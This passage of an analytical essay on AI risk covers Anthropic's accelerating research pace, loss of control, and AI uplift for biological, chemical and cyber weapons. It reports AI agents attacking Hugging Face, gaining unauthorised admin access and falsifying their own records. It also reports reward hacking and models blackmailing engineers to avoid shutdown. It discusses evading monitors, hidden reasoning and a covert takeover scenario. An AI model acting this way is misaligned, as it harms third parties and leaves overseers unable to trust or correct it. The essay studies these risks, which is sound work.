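*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that members of the METR team disagreed among themselves. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had far better access than any previous outsider, but Anthropic still set the limits.

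### A later start instead of AI assistance

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's doubled pace. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's overall pace did not double twice.

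This explanation fits the timing, and METR accepts that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast afterwards, and most of METR's evidence on that is redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models show a real acceleration rather than a single jump at Mythos. But reasoning training could also have made progress faster for a long time. A further rise in pace, from two times the old rate to three or four, would be stronger evidence that AI assistance is speeding up research, because a new training method Anthropic adopted in 2025 would be less likely to explain it.

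Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping researchers. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of this is due to AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Because experiments need compute as well as labour, she squares those figures, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

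Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. In July, Kwa guessed that speeding up researchers 3.5-fold would double the overall pace of research and development. If Cotra is right, however, AI already helps Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests, and compute shortages keep some of that help from showing up as faster progress.

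### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

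DeepMind's report is a useful check on figures about code because it suggests that a company can automate most of its programming without improving its models any faster. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies may use AI differently and each has its own index. A steady pace also doesn't mean that AI contributed nothing. If new ideas are getting harder to find, as most economists who study research expect, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

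Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He was using the term in its broad sense. AI could be a major reason for the gains even if they came no faster than before, so he did not necessarily contradict the October report. AI may also have begun to speed up DeepMind's work since then, but a new reading of the company's capability index would be better evidence of that than an interview.

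### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains that the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from automated research, not from more compute or other inputs.

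In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, found that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

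Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

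Under the policy, either an observation or an expectation is enough for the threshold to apply, so Anthropic could accept that it applied without agreeing that AI had already doubled the company's pace. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that it had. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose anything that might later surprise investors, so the filing is not independent confirmation of METR's estimate.

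A threshold based on expectations is still useful, because a company that waits for a clear trend in its benchmark scores may learn of the acceleration months after it began. But outsiders can't easily judge a private forecast. If a law copied Anthropic's threshold, regulators would need to see the forecast as well as the scores, or a company could avoid the threshold by forecasting less acceleration.

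### How far this is from an explosion

A year's progress takes six months at twice the old pace. That is a large change but well short of an intelligence explosion. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automated research were not yet large enough to trigger one, though newer systems were probably getting close. They wrote this before METR published its assessment, and if METR's central estimate is right, the remaining gap is smaller.

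Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In the feedback loop he describes, more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI.

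The first step now looks much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. On the second step, the pace of progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, when AI researchers are far more numerous. The third step looks only a little stronger, because some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier than before. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, easier progress accounts for even more of the speed-up, and AI labour for less. Davidson concludes that it could still go either way.

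People also still direct the research. METR understood that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *rTaste* (2026) cites an earlier METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. In *rTaste*'s own tests, the experiments proposed by a team of agents were, on average, not measurably better than those proposed by a single agent running the same model. A company with millions of AI researchers might therefore gain less from them than their number suggests.

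Forecasts depend heavily on how long the latest trends last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published forecast of AI progress, the probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement would improve as quickly in a leading company's huge training runs as it did on one chip.

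Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than people can handle.

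## Whether people would lose control

Faster AI progress would be much less worrying if every new system did what its developers intended, or if they could always fix one that didn't. People who expect a loss of control doubt both. They argue that training can't guarantee what goals a system will pursue, that gaining resources and continuing to run would help systems with very different goals, and that an intelligence explosion would weaken the oversight that might catch a fault. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or resenting people.

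### What training leaves open

Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, but they can't directly choose the goal behind that behaviour. A model rewarded for passing a test may learn to do the task, or to do whatever produces a pass. Both lead to the same behaviour until the model finds a way to cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from about ten years ago, in which a boat-racing program kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

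Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. An OpenAI agent whose task was to recreate a software package got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Its written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was allowed. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced it.

What a model learns also depends on its earlier training. Alignment training is intended to instil good goals and values, but *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers can use this to improve a model, but it also means they can't judge its values from the last stage of training alone.

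None of this proves that a superintelligence would have bad goals, though MIRI thinks it very likely would. That is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody can guarantee good goals, because a developer might give a superintelligence good goals without being able to prove it.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Shulman and Armstrong point out that resources help with almost any goal, and the same is true of staying switched on. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is a high test score would both fail if someone shut them down or retrained them to pursue something else. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence when the same means serve many different goals.

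A system's reason to seek power may be weak. A system with a small task and plenty of time gains little from taking over a data centre and risks a great deal if someone notices. A system's goal can also include limits, such as staying within its permissions and stopping when told to. A system that had such a goal would defeat it by seizing resources. The argument therefore depends on whether training instils these limits as firmly as the goal of finishing the task.

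### What an explosion adds

An intelligence explosion would give people less time and fewer chances to find faults. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to recognise problems as well as the opportunity to notice them. For example, a researcher who has not written or read training code for a year may not be able to inspect it well.

AI models' reasoning is already getting harder to monitor. Developers catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

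Ord worries that a misaligned system could deliberately corrupt its successors, but a system could also do so unintentionally. If an AI system grading a new model's answers failed to recognise some kind of cheating, it would reward that cheating, and the new model would learn to cheat that way more often. That model might then grade its own successor even more leniently.

### Goal drift over twenty generations

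Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose that each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended goals, that the outcomes are independent, and that nobody corrects a generation that has lost them. The chance that the goals survive 20 generations is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Over six generations, the number Häggström imagined for Claude, it is about 89%. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving 20 generations, each generation would need about a 99.95% chance of keeping them, or one failure in 2,000.

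Nobody has measured the 98%, and both other assumptions are open to dispute. The most important assumption is that nobody corrects a fault. Let *c* be the chance that a faulty generation has a sound successor, because developers find the fault and train it away. If *g* is the chance that the current generation is sound, the chance that the next one is sound is 0.98*g* + *c*(1 − *g*). If the first system is sound, this formula gives the following results.

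| Chance of correcting a faulty generation (*c*) | Chance that the 20th generation is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 98% |

Even mediocre correction makes a large difference, but every row still has a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 generations is faulty. Optimists can accept that risk because they expect developers to replace the faulty system before it does lasting harm, but MIRI can't because it expects a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals to prevent its own replacement. If MIRI is right, *c* falls towards zero when correction is most needed.

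Failures in different generations are probably not independent, because successive generations share methods and code. At one extreme, a training method might have a 2% chance of failing in every generation and a 98% chance of working in every generation. Developers would then face a single 2% risk instead of 20, and the goals would have a 98% chance of surviving. The risk might also grow as systems become harder to check. If it started at 2% and rose by one percentage point per generation, the chance of getting through all 20 without a fault would be about 8%.

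### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes comes from cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026. Tens of thousands of agents had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

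Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that an agent set up the main unsanctioned message board on 8 July and that over 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Of these agents, 700 attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. They ran commands on its servers and obtained some private data.

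About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The agents divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The agents were only trying to do well on a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But a paper about the test led them to think that a grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, and most attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

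Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and was unethical, but joined anyway. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to damage real systems, then took it as permission when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently given them some sense of right and wrong, but for most of them it was weaker than the wish to pass and to help the group.

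Agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their target was the imaginary grader, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But investigators relied on the same records, so an agent that learned to fool the grader could have fooled the investigators too.

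### How close this came to lasting loss of control

OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time. It did not learn that they had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the agents on the message board stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was presumably luck. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

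But the loss was temporary. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. Several agents had joined experiments that ended their own runs, which is the opposite of what you would expect from a simple argument about self-preservation. However, the group's project continued after those runs ended. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which carried on the work. OpenAI also found agents gaining access and collecting information they didn't need for their own tasks, because it might be useful to the group. This is a fairly clear small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

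OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they may work less well against misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

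Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much darker conclusion in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She judges the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to "full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents running a hidden operation inside an AI company, where they recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the monitoring and slowly gain control of how the company builds its next systems. By then, governments and armies may depend on those systems. In August, she thought agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months.

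Progress towards an event that has never happened is hard to measure, and most of the later steps in this scenario are untested. Cotra stresses that the July agents made little effort to stay hidden, but argues that they probably could have done more if they had been trying to fool people, and that the next group might try. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission and go unnoticed for days, but only weak evidence that they could stay hidden for months or survive a determined effort to remove them.

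The investigation could not settle that question. OpenAI limited it to seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators report that it disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions.

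Other companies' models have done similar things, so the problem was not limited to one badly designed test at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Here too the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

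### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its good behaviour has to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports research on this at Anthropic, done after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas.

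The obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. It mainly taught the model to pass the test, which made the test less useful to developers.

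Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by training the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model matched the best result on the test with 28 times less data and did better on a broader audit. Advising someone in a chat is quite unlike acting alone with access to tools, so this is strong evidence that some training carries over widely. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

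The method's success depended heavily on the last step of preparing the conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. The dilemmas were also fictional, and a more capable model might recognise them as tests. Anthropic has used these methods in later models and reports that those models are much better aligned, but Claude Mythos 5 still took its unauthorised actions.

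Anthropic was less optimistic in December, when Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results are fairly easy to reconcile with this, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the obvious training carried over badly, and they needed many attempts to find something better. The harder problem is knowing, before relying on a new model, whether its training has carried over or has only taught it to pass the available tests.

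### How far experts disagree

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, found that some experts think a loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report, which came out before the Hugging Face incident, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control.

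The disagreement is partly about whether today's models are a good guide to later ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, yet remains very worried about future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect developers to deal with deception as they deal with other engineering problems. Another year of good behaviour will therefore look like progress to people who share their view, but will do little to reassure those who agree with Hubinger.

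### Using AI to make AI safe

AI could speed up safety research as well as the work that makes models more capable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including violations of privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models by itself. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on the chosen benchmarks without making the models less capable.

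Optimists can build on this result by arguing that developers would use each generation to study the next, fix its faults and continue only when it passed their tests. A sound system would then help produce another, with many more researchers working on safety than there are today. Companies have also shown they can learn from failures. Since July, OpenAI has been training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

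However, Kutasov and colleagues had already shown that a model can improve on a test of alignment while behaving no better elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it is very hard to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. An automated test can show within hours whether a change made training faster, but no comparable test shows whether a model would behave well once it had the power to do serious harm. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, even if companies devoted the same number of AI researchers to each.

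Correcting faults also takes time. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages in late May. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first message. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would cover almost two years of progress at today's pace. Several generations of AI could inherit a fault before anyone understood it. Faster AI monitoring could shorten the delay, and a rule that made developers wait between generations could also help.

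The most awkward problem is that AI would do much of the checking. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help. They used about $400,000 worth of it, mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

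A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong adds that people reading individual transcripts may not see that agents are working together. An employee overseeing thousands of agents will mostly read AI-written summaries, and a sympathetic summary could make the behaviour look harmless. This could happen without a conspiracy, because related models tend to excuse the same things.

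Developers can reduce the problem without solving it. They could use older models too weak to carry out a complicated deception, or checkers from different companies. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. Developers could also read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses tools that translate this activity into text as part of its monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

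Developers could also plant faults and count how many the checkers find. This would give them a measured detection rate to replace guesses like those in the table. But they can only plant faults they have thought of, and a capable system's most dangerous faults may be ones nobody has imagined.

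## Whether such systems would yield weapons of mass destruction

A perfectly obedient AI could still help someone kill thousands of people, so the premise about weapons needs its own evidence. It combines three independent claims: that AI will help more people make known biological or chemical weapons, that it will give some state a decisive military technology, and that very fast research will produce weapons nobody has thought of yet.

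"Mass destruction" also covers a wide range of harm. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people in 1945, and a new weapon with a comparable effect would meet the UN's definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. AI could therefore make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain without threatening humanity's survival.

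### A laboratory trial with beginners

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools such as a search engine. Computer-based tests suggest that uplift in biology is large. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

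Making something in a laboratory is harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how AI affects laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

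The participants attempted five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff set the objectives but gave no instructions on how to reach them. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

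AI did seem to help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all five tasks, AI increased success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI of mid-2025 therefore probably gave beginners modest help. Nobody knows how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help them, because no follow-up trial has been published.

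### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

An expert who writes a test question has already done part of the work by deciding what matters and describing it in the right terms. A beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

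People also fail to use a model's full capabilities. In Zhang's tests, AI working alone often did better than novices using it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the models, though neither uploading more pictures nor using AI more heavily predicted success at growing cells.

Some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognising unhealthy cells, are hard to put into words. People learn them largely by watching and practising, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work is also less forgiving than a test, because one mistake can ruin a month of work, while a wrong answer on a test doesn't take away credit for the correct ones.

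The trial was easier than a real weapons project in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy equipment, find materials, avoid the police or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined group could take years.

### What current models add

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon of this kind. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but, as a precaution, treated it as having reached CB-1.

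Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22. Specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with its help were less impressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it no more useful than a web search. The model kept returning to the same design, presented guesses as figures, and was sometimes wrong about scale by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge it usually caught these errors, while others carried them forward.

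Trained scientists may gain more from AI than beginners do, and they need less help to become dangerous. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. If AI lets scientists work competently in neighbouring fields, more people could try to build a weapon, even if beginners remain incapable of it.

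Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. In June, it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that scientists would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with that model in 16 hours, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not specified what score would cross the threshold. The threshold's wording also changed in August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes it harder to track progress from one model to the next.

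OpenAI's results are uneven too. Its leading models far outscored virologists on the same virology test, but GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026, scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the users included state-backed research groups. Much legitimate medical research looks similar, so this does not prove that anyone was building a weapon. But the suspicious use by state-backed groups poses a problem for proposals to reserve advanced AI for governments.

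The claim about known weapons is mainly a reason to control who can use a model's dangerous abilities, and a company can do some of that itself. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If these controls work, barring civilians from developing such a model is harder to justify. But the controls fail if someone steals the weights, and they don't cover an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could misuse unless its developer removed the dangerous knowledge during training.

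### Five steps and many attempts

A weapons project has many steps, and failure at any one can stop it. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a group has a 30% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If AI raises the chance of completing two of the steps to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9^2 × 0.3^3, or about 2.2%. That is a ninefold increase, but the project would still fail about 98 times in 100.

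The danger to the public depends on how many groups try. If *p* is each group's chance of success and *n* groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of attempts | Without AI (0.24% each) | With AI (2.2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 100 | 22% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 91% | Almost 100% |

AI could also increase the number of attempts by making success look more likely. If 10 groups would try without AI and 100 with it, the chance of at least one success rises from 2.4% to 89%. A small improvement in each group's chances can therefore matter a great deal if many people want to cause mass death, though very few seem to.

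Retrying a failed step helps a group even more than restarting the whole project. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing a 30% step rises to 66%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 12%, a fiftyfold increase without any AI. Patience, money and the ability to recognise a failure may therefore matter more than better instructions, although AI could help people find out what went wrong.

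In practice, the steps are not independent of one another, and neither are the attempts. Someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next, so gains on separate tasks do not multiply. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing them all, but Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the three core tasks together. Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If every group needs an item that suppliers sell only after checking the buyer, and there is a 30% chance that those checks have a gap anyone could find, the chance that any group succeeds cannot exceed 30%, however many try.

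Forecasters expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to rise by a smaller factor than the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that this risk would double if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks, and helping beginners would do little to change the number of accidents.

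### Whether a cyberattack belongs in the category

AI is further advanced in hacking than in biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) gives the company's definition. A model is critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit severe flaws unknown to the software's makers, or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some of its work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might meet the threshold. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold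 After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI had concluded by early September that it did.

OpenAI's threshold measures how well a model can break into computers. The UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction depends on how much a weapon destroys, and most break-ins destroy nothing physical. The 2017 NotPetya attack did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide but is not known to have killed anyone. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December could expose enormous numbers of secrets, which would be extremely harmful but would not be mass destruction under the UN's definition.

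A cyberattack could still kill on a large scale by disabling something people need to stay alive. If an attack cut off a country's electricity for months, its supplies of water, food and medicine would begin to fail. The number of deaths would depend on how quickly engineers restored the power and how well hospitals had prepared, so an attacker could not count on a particular result. It is reasonable to compare an attack like this to a weapon of mass destruction, but not to put all hacking in the same category.

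Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it. A law that treated this skill as a weapon of mass destruction would therefore take away some of the best tools for defence. Versions of Astra are already in public use. A narrower law could restrict attacks on power grids and other vital systems, whatever tools the attacker used.

### Decisive military technology

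Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a state far ahead in AI could develop "superweapons" and gain a monopoly on strategic power. Some of these would not be weapons of mass destruction themselves but could make existing ones much easier to use. For example, a country that could track every enemy submarine or shoot down every enemy missile could threaten others with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation.

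Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. A sudden lead is plausible there because a state can copy and use new software at once, whereas it has to build missiles and satellites.

A physical superweapon would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose that a rival has 1,000 nuclear warheads. A defence that stops 99% of them lets ten through, which could destroy ten cities. Even one that stops 99.9% lets one through on average. To be 95% confident of a 99.9% success rate from tests alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful interceptions in a row. Simulations could replace many of these tests, but they might leave out a decoy or tactic that the rival had kept secret. Leaders might therefore hesitate to stake their country on such a weapon even if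 AI had designed it perfectly.

Fear of a superweapon could also lead a rival to attack before one existed, so this claim matters even to someone who doubts that AI could produce one quickly. But the danger comes mainly from states, since a company would need a government's help to build and use a national missile defence. This is a reason for international control, or for a government to make sure it gets the technology first. It gives little reason to think the world would be safer if civilians stopped and governments continued.

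### Weapons nobody has conceived

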